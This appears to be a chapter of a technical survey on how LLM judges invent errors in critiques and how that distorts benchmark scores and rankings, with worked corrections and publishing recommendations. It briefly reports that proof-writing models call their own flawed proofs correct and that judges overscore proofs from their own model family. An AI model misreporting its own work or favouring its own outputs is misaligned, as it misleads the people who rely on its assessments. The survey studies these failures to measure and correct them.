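On proofs set aside for validation, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. But the judge had been trained to score well with the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could mean only that it had learned to write what the meta-verifier scores highly. Expert ratings of the critiques would have been much stronger evidence.

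Shao and colleagues used the same idea on the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the judge could easily find flaws. They therefore gave it this reward, provided the format was right:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × meta-verification)

A model that claims its worthless proof is perfect earns 0, while one that accurately describes the proof's flaws earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model gains much more by avoiding errors than by admitting them.

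### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proofs became harder, experts needed longer to label them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with this procedure:

1. The judge writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, a model makes m checks of whether the problem is real. The critique is valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. Take the lowest score that any critique gave. If at least k of the critiques with that score are valid, the proof receives that score.
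4. If no critique contains a valid problem, the proof receives 1.
5. In all other cases, discard the proof or send it to an expert.

With made-up settings of n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, suppose six critiques score a proof 1 and two score it 0. If the checks confirm both critiques that scored it 0, the label is 0. If they confirm neither, the label is 1. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert. The threshold k prevents a single persuasive but false critique from deciding the label.

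This procedure produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' labels, but give no figures. They also trained the final judge both to write critiques and to check them, so it may confirm its own misunderstandings.

The second model has an easier task when experts have already marked the errors. *AdvancedMathBench* instructs it to compare the judge's reported errors with the experts' annotations and not to grade the proof itself. It doesn't count errors reported after the first fatal one as false, presumably because the proof has already failed by then. Checking against annotations is more reliable than asking for the model's own opinion, though a real error that the experts missed would count as false.

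### Separating serious errors from minor ones

A proof can contain a real error and still be acceptable. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline in which the judge sorts its complaints about a proof into critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional step reviews each complaint and deletes any that isn't real. The model then revises its proof, and the judge checks it again. With each of three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

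The model's instructions encourage it to rewrite a passage even when it disagrees with the complaint, to prevent the same misunderstanding next time. Rewriting is a sensible way to improve a proof, but it doesn't help count errors, because the complaint can disappear after the revision whether or not the error existed.

Huang and Yang found that passages with a reported critical error almost always needed some revision, even when the error wasn't critical. Some of the reported gaps were trivial. These are impressions from long use, and the paper gives no figures on the judge's reliability or on how much the review step helped.

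Nie and colleagues provide figures. They assume that experts have little time and that valid solutions are rare, so losing one is costly. The aim is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than, say, 5% of the valid ones. They call this one-sided verification. Their method works like this:

1. A model looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter. It always has the full solution in view, since a step can look wrong out of context.
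2. A second call receives the problem, the solution and one alleged error, and labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". This happens 16 times for each error.
3. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. The program rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

For comparison, the same model also judged each whole solution 16 times. The experiment used weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

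| Test set | Votes on whole solutions | Votes on each alleged error | The same, with a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, a university competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, experts would have had to read 46% fewer invalid solutions than with whole-solution voting, or 57% fewer with the trained checker. On Hard2Verify, the untrained method used about 187,000 tokens per solution, half of them for the repeated checks.

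These results somewhat overstate performance because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they tested. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. The method then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Whole-solution voting, under the same rule, rejected no solutions, valid or invalid. Because the test included only 50 valid solutions, the method's true rate of wrongful rejections could be as high as about 14%.

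Nie and colleagues needed examples of real errors to train their checker, and took them from solutions known to be wrong. They kept an alleged error only if at least three of five checks, made with the reference answer in view, confirmed it. When they skipped this screening, the share of invalid solutions that the trained checker rejected fell by 0.6 to 4.8 points. A judge can also make false complaints about a wrong solution, so people who label complaints can't take a response's failure as confirmation of everything the judge wrote about it.

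Nie and colleagues also used stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. In all 11, they found mistakes that human experts confirmed, though the main results held once these were corrected. This shows that the method finds real errors in difficult work, but not how many false errors it also reports.

### What the second model needs to see

A second model can confirm a reported error only if it has the text that supposedly contains the error. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which GPT-5 wrote one review of each of 22,977 papers. The model could run code to test mathematics and code snippets. After drafting a review, it checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual problems, then revised it.

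After that, another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked every finished review, and people inspected the ones it flagged. It looked for offensive language, bias, missing sections and details that revealed who the authors were. But o4-mini did not receive the papers, so it could not detect an invented error. "The main results lack error bars" reads the same whether or not the paper has error bars. A claim that a second model checks every critique is therefore hard to assess without knowing what that model receives.

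False claims got through the first check. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones, on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. They also rated the AI reviews as more likely to contain technical errors themselves, by 0.22 points. The respondents were volunteers, so their views may not be typical.

Later stages can also lose true complaints. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues found that the stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53.3% of the errors planted for it, but the final review mentioned only 44.8% of them. The loss could have happened while the model combined its findings or criticised its own draft.

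A narrow check against an outside source worked well. A commercial tool looked up all 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and flagged ten as uncertain or fake. People checked those ten and found only one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

### When more votes help

Suppose five checks of an alleged error are independent and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

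10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94

If five checks are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But five calls to one model are rarely independent. If the model always misjudges the same 20% of claims and gets the rest right, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, however many times you call it.

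When a model checks the same claim several times, its mistakes are probably partly independent and partly repeated. Suppose the model always misjudges 15% of claims and makes independent mistakes on the others, with an overall accuracy of 80%. A majority vote of five checks is then right about 85% of the time. The extra votes remove nearly all the independent mistakes, but the model still misjudges the same 15% of claims.

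The data from Nie and colleagues show the same levelling off. When GPT-OSS-120B judged whole solutions, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the share of invalid Putnam solutions it rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%, while the share for the research problems stayed at 35.6%. More votes did help when the model checked single errors under a stricter rule that allowed no valid solution to be rejected. Under that rule, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the share of invalid research solutions it rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%. A threshold that strict requires a precise estimate of how often the model confirms an error, and extra votes make that estimate more precise.

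Votes from different models are more likely to be independent, since the leading models in the rubric study discussed earlier mostly made different errors. If the budget allows five checks, spreading them over several models of similar quality is probably better than asking one model five times.

The voting rule also matters. Huang and Yang accept a proof only if it passes the judge five times in a row. If the judge misses a particular flaw 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the flaw gets through all five checks only 0.03% of the time. But if the judge also makes a false complaint about a correct proof 10% of the time, that proof passes all five only 59% of the time. The rule suits someone who must not publish a flawed proof, but a majority vote is better for a team counting errors, because requiring five passes would make it count far too many.

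### Choosing a check

The best order is to start with the complaints a program can settle, then try a repair if the complaint is about quality, and have a second model check the rest. People should review complaints that these checks can't settle and any single complaint that decides an important verdict.

People should also read a random sample of everything else, including the complaints that the checks dropped, since some of those will be real. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), people review a random 20% of the verdicts on proofs and accept the rest if they disagree with no more than 20% of the sample. That limit is too loose for comparing models, because a judge could be wrong about one proof in five and still pass, while the models may differ by only a few points. It's more useful to measure the checker's mistakes on the sample and correct the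 total with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| Claim in the critique | First check | When a person must look |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails on a given input | Run the code on that input | The task doesn't settle what the output should be |
| A calculation is wrong | Recompute it | The dispute is about units, rounding or which formula applies |
| A plan contains an impossible action | Run a plan checker | A model wrote the rules that the checker uses |
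| A formal statement doesn't match the problem | Search for a counterexample and for contradictory assumptions | The search finds nothing, or only an odd case such as n = 0 |
| A step in an ordinary proof is false | Ask for a counterexample, then have several models check the step | The votes are split, or the whole verdict depends on this step |
| The response says something, or leaves it out | Search for the quotation or the missing content | The search finds only part of it, or a possible paraphrase |
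| A cited work doesn't exist | Look it up in an index | The index has no entry, or the details differ |
| A fact about the world is wrong | Have a second model check it against a source | The sources disagree, or the fact may have changed recently |
| The wording is awkward or unclear | Correct it and compare the versions | The judge called the problem serious, but correcting it brought no improvement |
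| The response breaks a requirement | Find the words that set the requirement | The words can reasonably be read either way |

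## What false critiques do to benchmark scores and rankings

An invented error that nobody catches usually affects a score, most simply through a deduction. Markers of competition proofs use a scheme that lists how many points each step earns and each flaw loses. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives the scheme for a seven-point problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. One of its rules caps the score at five if the proof's main lemma is flawed, so a judge that wrongly reports a flaw in the lemma lowers a perfect proof's score from seven to five. The published average then includes the lower score without showing that a false claim caused it.

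A false claim can also lead a judge to mark a criterion as unmet when the response meets it. If a response has to meet every criterion to pass, one such error turns a pass into a fail. A phantom criterion can do the same to any response that reasonably doesn't address it.

The third route is an error table, which counts a system's mistakes by type. A false complaint makes the table inaccurate even when the response deserved to fail, because it adds a mistake the system didn't make.

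### How a judge can reverse a ranking

False complaints lower scores, but they distort a ranking most when they hit some systems harder than others. In this made-up example, the false-fault rate is the share of a system's correct answers that the judge faults:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly correct | 80% | 75% |
| False-fault rate | 12% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
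| Observed score | 71.4% | 74.8% |

A's observed score is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.714, and B's is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.7475. A loses 8.6 points and B loses only 0.25, so the weaker system ranks higher. This could happen if A writes terse answers and the judge mistakes skipped steps for errors.

Both calculations use the same equation:

observed score = true score × (1 − false-fault rate) + (1 − true score) × pass rate on wrong answers

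Solving it for the true score gives the correction:

true score = (observed score − pass rate on wrong answers) / (1 − false-fault rate − pass rate on wrong answers)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to a score instead of a share of false claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for any accuracy figure that comes from a judge. It restores the right scores here:

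- A: (0.714 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.05) = 0.664 / 0.83 = 80%
- B: (0.7475 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.05) = 0.6975 / 0.93 = 75%

Now suppose the team measures only the average false-fault rate of 7% and uses it for both systems. The corrected scores are 0.664 / 0.88 = 75.5% for A and 0.6975 / 0.88 = 79.3% for B, so the order is still wrong. A pooled correction cannot fix the order because it applies the same increasing formula to every score.

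If the judge made errors at the same rates on both systems, only chance could change their order. With rates of 7% and 5%, A's lead would only shrink from 5 points to 4.4. In the example, the order reverses once A's false-fault rate passes about 8% while B's stays at 2%.

### Evidence that judges err unevenly

Ma and colleagues had experts mark 435 proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written the proofs. The researchers used the marks to develop a judge called ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

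Among ProofGrader's larger errors, over-crediting (10.8%) and under-crediting (12.2%) were about equally common. It gave too much credit to proofs that imitated the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced methods, even when a central claim was false. It gave too little when it penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice or demanded excessive detail.

Errors in both directions can cancel in an overall average. A single run of o3 had an average error of only −0.008 points across all the proofs. The picture changes when the proofs are split by author. This table shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the experts' scores on average:

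| Judge | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | DeepSeek's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

If o3 and Gemini wrote equally good proofs, o3 as judge would put Gemini ahead by about 0.7 points, and Gemini as judge would put itself ahead by 1.5. Ma and colleagues point out that Gemini and DeepSeek overscored their own proofs. But all three judges also scored Gemini's proofs more leniently than o3's, so averaging their scores would still give Gemini an undeserved lead of about one point. These results come from 2025 models with 145 proofs each, and newer judges may have different biases.

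A judge's scoring errors also depend on the quality of the work. Without a reference or marking scheme, o3 overscored the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average and gave the strongest ones 0.8 points less than it did when it had both. Such a judge narrows the gap between the scores of strong and weak systems.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions, choosing each error to lower the mark by a set number of points. Their grader, which is newer than ProofGrader, had a 14% lower grading error. It has a model write a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each one is. This may be a good way to find the mark, but most of the justifications argue for a wrong one, so they shouldn't be used as a record of the proof's errors. Even the two experts gave identical marks only 58% of the time,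 though they were within a point of each other on 85% of the solutions.

Uneven errors also distort comparisons between prompts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then tried different follow-up messages. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. In an audit of 288 responses, it had an F1 score of 0.92, which most people would accept. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% after one kind of prompt to 33.3% after another. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain that spread.

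A larger audit that used the same questions under each prompt gave firmer evidence. By the scorer's count, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. A separate LLM rater put the difference at 2.3 points, with too much uncertainty to rule out no difference, and a second rater also found 2.3. In two other comparisons, the direction of the difference stayed the same. The raters are also models, so the smaller figure isn't certain, but the F1 score alone would have given a reader no reason to doubt the larger one.

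*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found signs that judges favour models from their own family, and recommends measuring error rates for each pairing of judge and model. This takes a lot of labelling, but without it we have to assume that the judge treats every system alike.

### Why the placement of errors matters

Even within one set of answers, some errors affect a comparison and others don't. Feng and colleagues worked this out exactly for a different kind of choice. A model states how confident it is in each answer, and a developer picks between two rules for adjusting that confidence. The usual criterion is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. When a grader supplies the labels, its mistakes shift the difference between the two rules' Brier scores by:

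shift = −2 × average of [(rule 1's confidence − rule 2's confidence) × (grader's label − true label)]

A negative shift favours rule 1. Suppose an answer is correct, rule 1 gives it a confidence of 0.72 and rule 2 gives it 1.00. If the grader marks the answer wrong, that answer contributes −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56 to the average, which favours rule 1 even though it gave the correct answer lower confidence. If both rules had given the same confidence, the grader's mistake would have had no effect.

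Feng and colleagues first saw the problem with exact string matching, which accepts an answer only if it repeats a reference. On 141 answers, it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the wrong ones. Every error therefore favoured whichever rule placed less confidence in the answers. The chosen rules beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points on the string-matching labels, but were 0.103 worse on human labels. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, they would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat on new questions, the rules were 0.017 worse, a difference that chance could explain.

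LLM judges did better, and every one tested made the same choice as the humans on the full set of 141 answers. Problems appeared in smaller groups, where Feng and colleagues examined 48 combinations of two rules and a group of answers. A judge that scored answers on a five-point scale moved the comparison away from the human result in 29 of them, or 21 when it ran on a different model. A judge that only picked an error category, which a fixed table then turned into a score, did so in 4 with either model.

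In one group, the five-point judge led to the wrong choice. Feng and colleagues then shuffled its errors among similar answers without changing their number or size. Only 8.2% of the shuffles still led to the wrong choice, so it depended on which answers the judge got wrong. A benchmark that reports only its judge's average error doesn't show which answers those are.

### Smooth rankings from noisy judgments

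A stable ranking is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If a judge follows its rubric, the five scores should largely predict the verdict.

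The judges' scores on the five criteria often didn't explain their overall verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, and about 90% for the same model without it. Scores on most pairs of criteria were also correlated above 0.93. A chart of such scores may therefore appear to show that a system is weak on completeness when it mostly shows that the judge rated the responses poorly overall.

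None of this proves that the judges made false claims. A sensible judge might weigh safety heavily for one question and ignore it for another, and a single formula for all 500 questions would miss that. The judges are also old models.

Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that gives each player one number based on wins and losses. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ratings hide the uncertainty in the verdicts. Some of the close fit between criteria and ratings probably comes from averaging, since each rating summarises hundreds of comparisons and random errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so even with a million questions, system B would still be 3.4 points ahead of system A, and the interval around that false lead would be tiny.

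### When the correction doesn't work

The correction needs good estimates of the error rates, which require many labels. Crayton tried a separate correction for each prompt in one comparison, using 48 labelled responses per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

Corrected scores are less reliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the corrected score becomes unstable when the denominator in the correction is small. If a judge faults 45% of correct answers and passes 45% of wrong ones, the denominator is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score.

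If the judge never reports a failure, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-facing agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported a failure rate of 0%. Without human labels, that figure did not limit how high the true rate could be.

Correcting scores with error rates from an unusual sample can also give absurd results. *AdvancedMathBench* ranks models by how often an automatic judge accepts their proofs. On 94 proofs with expert labels, that judge wrongly accepted 15% of the invalid ones. At that rate, a model that never wrote a valid proof would score about 15%, but GPT-OSS-120B scored only 2.2% on the doctoral-level problems, so the correction gives it a negative score. The likely reason is that the 94 proofs came from a collection chosen for plausible errors, and the judge rejects ordinary bad proofs more reliably.

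The labelled sample should therefore be drawn at random from each system's own responses. Such a sample also allows a simpler method. Suppose experts find 79% of A's sampled answers correct, while the judge passes 70.6% of the same answers and 71.4% of all A's answers. By the judge's measure, the sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the estimate of A's accuracy is 79 + (71.4 − 70.6) = 79.8%. A refinement called PPI++, also covered in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scales the adjustment in brackets to make the estimate more precise.

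### Benchmarks that grade critics

Some benchmarks test the judges themselves. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), an early example, had 17 models judge responses to questions in mathematics, common sense, code and other areas. It scored each critique by whether the model correctly classified the response as right or wrong. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 86, compared with about 51 for guessing.

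This score does not penalize false reasons. If a response adds 17 and 25 and gets 43, a judge that says "it should have multiplied" earns as much credit as one that finds the addition error. *CriticBench* also had models use their critiques to correct the responses. A false reason could do harm at that step, but the benchmark checked only whether the final answer was right.

Newer benchmarks compare the errors a judge reports with errors that experts or authors have identified. *AdvancedMathBench* does this for 888 proofs. Experts marked the first fatal error in each invalid proof and any minor errors before it. A reported error counts as a match only if it names the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof. GPT-OSS-120B does the matching and assigns one of four levels:

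| Level | What the judge did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Right verdict, every relevant error found, no important false ones | 1 |
| Basic match | Rightly rejected the proof and found the fatal error, but missed minor errors or added a few false ones | 0.75 |
| Poor match | Rightly rejected the proof, but missed the fatal error or buried it among false ones | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | Accepted a flawed proof or rejected a sound one | 0 |

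Counting reasons lowers scores considerably. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but scored 55.1% on them under the matching rule. If that score is the average of the levels, a correct rejection can lose at most half a point, so at least about half of GPT-5.5's correct rejections were not exact matches. On the combined measure for valid and flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 fell from 76.0 to 64.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 74.1 to 65.1, which put DeepSeek in first place.

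The rule is still generous, since a judge that rejects a flawed proof for an entirely invented reason gets half marks. The valid proofs are a better test for invented errors, because any serious error a judge reports in them is false. GPT-5.5 faulted about 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always by treating a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.8 faulted about 4%, but it also accepted 62% of the flawed proofs.

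### Strict and inclusive matching

ArxivMathGradingBench uses published research instead of proofs written by models. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed a combined 109 errors. A judge reads the original version of each paper and lists the errors it finds. GPT-5.4 mini then uses one of two rules to decide whether the location of each listed error matches that of a disclosed one.

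- **Inclusive.** If the authors disclosed an error in Theorem 1, a complaint about Theorem 1 or anything inside its proof counts.
- **Strict.** Only a complaint about Theorem 1 itself counts, so a complaint about Proposition 1.1 inside its proof doesn't.

Under the inclusive rule, a judge can get credit for an invented error, such as a false complaint about Proposition 1.1 when the authors repaired Proposition 1.2. Under the strict rule, a judge that correctly identifies the faulty step can get nothing, while one that vaguely blames the theorem gets full credit. Barkallah and colleagues prefer the inclusive rule. They tested both on 35 papers, and their method, which splits a proof into self-contained pieces and checks each one, beat an ordinary judge either way, with a larger lead under the strict rule.

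Neither rule requires the judge to give the right reason. If one of a paper's ten numbered results is flawed, a judge that criticizes three at random will get credit for finding the error 30% of the time. A complaint that matches no known error may still be correct, because the authors may not have noticed or disclosed every mistake. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat the number of unmatched complaints as an upper limit on false alarms.

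Their second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, does compare reasons, using referees' reports on 16 proofs with 24 errors in total. In a single run, their method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its complaints were correct by this measure. The other 23% are not necessarily false, because the referees may have missed some errors. Only three of the proofs are free of errors, far too few to measure how often a judge faults correct work.

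### When models check the matches

These benchmarks are partly circular because models do much of the checking. In FirstProofGradingBench, GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of errors, wrote the critiques and decided which critiques matched the list. If it misinterprets a referee's objection the same way at each stage, a false claim could count as correct.

*AdvancedMathBench* has a longer chain. GPT-OSS-120B matches the errors, and its matches also served as the reward for training the judge that ranks models on writing proofs. GPT-OSS-120B is one of those ranked models. The benchmark has two safeguards: GPT-OSS-120B's matches agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time, and the trained judge's verdicts did well against expert labels on the 94 separate proofs. But the 96.7% is pooled across judges, so if most of the mistakes concern one judge's critiques, they could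 still change that judge's rank.

Using a different model for the matching helps, though perhaps less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three other LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the baseline of 27.5%. The study of 18 rubric judges discussed earlier was more reassuring because it found low overlap. The best safeguard is to have people redo a random sample of the matches for every judge in the ranking.

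### Error tables built from critiques

Several tools now automate error analysis. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a model explains why each rejected answer failed. In one version, the model then names the types of failure, counts them and lists the examples of each. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses one model to analyse every incorrect answer, then groups the resulting labels into categories. For *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of computer-using agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns failure codes to failed runs. Its instructions are to include a code even if the failure only partly fits. It also works from shortened text records without the screenshots, so it could easily report that an agent never saw something that was on the screen.

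These tools start from answers that a benchmark has already marked wrong. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* prompts the model to explain why exactly the answer was not accepted, which encourages the model to find a fault even if the answer was correct.

In the earlier example, the judge rejects 286 of every 1,000 answers from system A, and 96 of those are correct. If a model attributes every rejection to a fault in the answer, a third of A's error table describes mistakes that don't exist. For system B, the figure is 15 of about 253, or 6%. If most of A's 96 false entries are labelled "missing justification", the team may spend months on a weakness that A doesn't have.

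Even when the answers are wrong, the failure categories may be unreliable. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 check 2,316 answers to mathematics problems in eleven languages for "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a required detail but then drops or misuses it. This appeared to be the most common failure in all twelve models tested.

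But half of the failures had evidence for more than one category, and a program assigned each to whichever of those categories it tested for first. When Beesetty had the program test first for "reasoning drift", where a later step goes wrong and the error spreads, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all possible orders, the share of failures labelled collapse ranged from 26% to 76%.

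Native speakers then reviewed 179 of the answers. They agreed with the inspecting model almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.93) but barely on whether the failure was a collapse (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first on collapses at 0.66, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When the same model received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the original prompt.

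Some of the inspector's excess reports of collapse came from a defect in the benchmark. The Bengali and Chinese versions of one problem lacked a clause that the reference answer depended on. Models solved the problem they had received, and the inspector counted the mismatch with the reference answer as their error. In the round with this defect, the inspector reported collapse 4.2 times as often as people did, compared with 1.2 times in the other rounds.

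Beesetty recommends four checks before comparing such tables across models: reporting how often categories overlap, changing the order in which the program tests them, comparing the labels with human labels on a shared sample, and finding which questions any systematic disagreement comes from. The first two checks require no new labels.

### What a benchmark should publish

A reader can't recover any of this from a single score per system. A benchmark that relies on a judge should publish:

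1. **Error rates for each system.** Give the false-fault rate and the pass rate on wrong answers, with the counts behind them.
2. **Clean controls.** Include correct answers from every system, since a judge may handle one system's style well and another's badly. State who or what confirmed them.
3. **The raw critiques.** Publish all of them, with the prompt, the judge's exact version and everything it could see. Anyone can then run a quotation check or recount an error table.
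4. **A labelled sample.** Publish the labels for a random sample of each system's responses, along with the labellers' disagreements. Crayton released the responses, the scorer's labels and both raters' labels, which lets others repeat the comparison.
5. **The matching rule.** If a model matches reported errors to known ones, name the model and give results under both a strict and an inclusive rule.
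6. **An interval that includes the judge's errors.** Kim and colleagues did this for their model's matches between criticisms. Each time they resampled the papers, they also redrew the model's sensitivity and specificity, so uncertainty about the model widened the final interval.

For systems A and B, the main table could look like this, assuming 1,000 graded answers per system:

| System | Observed score | Correct answers faulted | Wrong answers passed | Corrected score | 95% interval |
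|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.4% | 36 of 300 | 5 of 100 | 80.0% | 75% to 85% |
| B | 74.8% | 6 of 300 | 5 of 100 | 75.0% | 72% to 78% |

After the correction, A leads again by 5 points, but if the samples are independent, the interval for that lead runs from about −1 to 11 points. Even with 800 expert labels, we can conclude only that A is probably better. Grading both systems on the same questions might narrow the interval. More clean controls for A would also narrow it, because A's false-fault rate is the largest single source of uncertainty.
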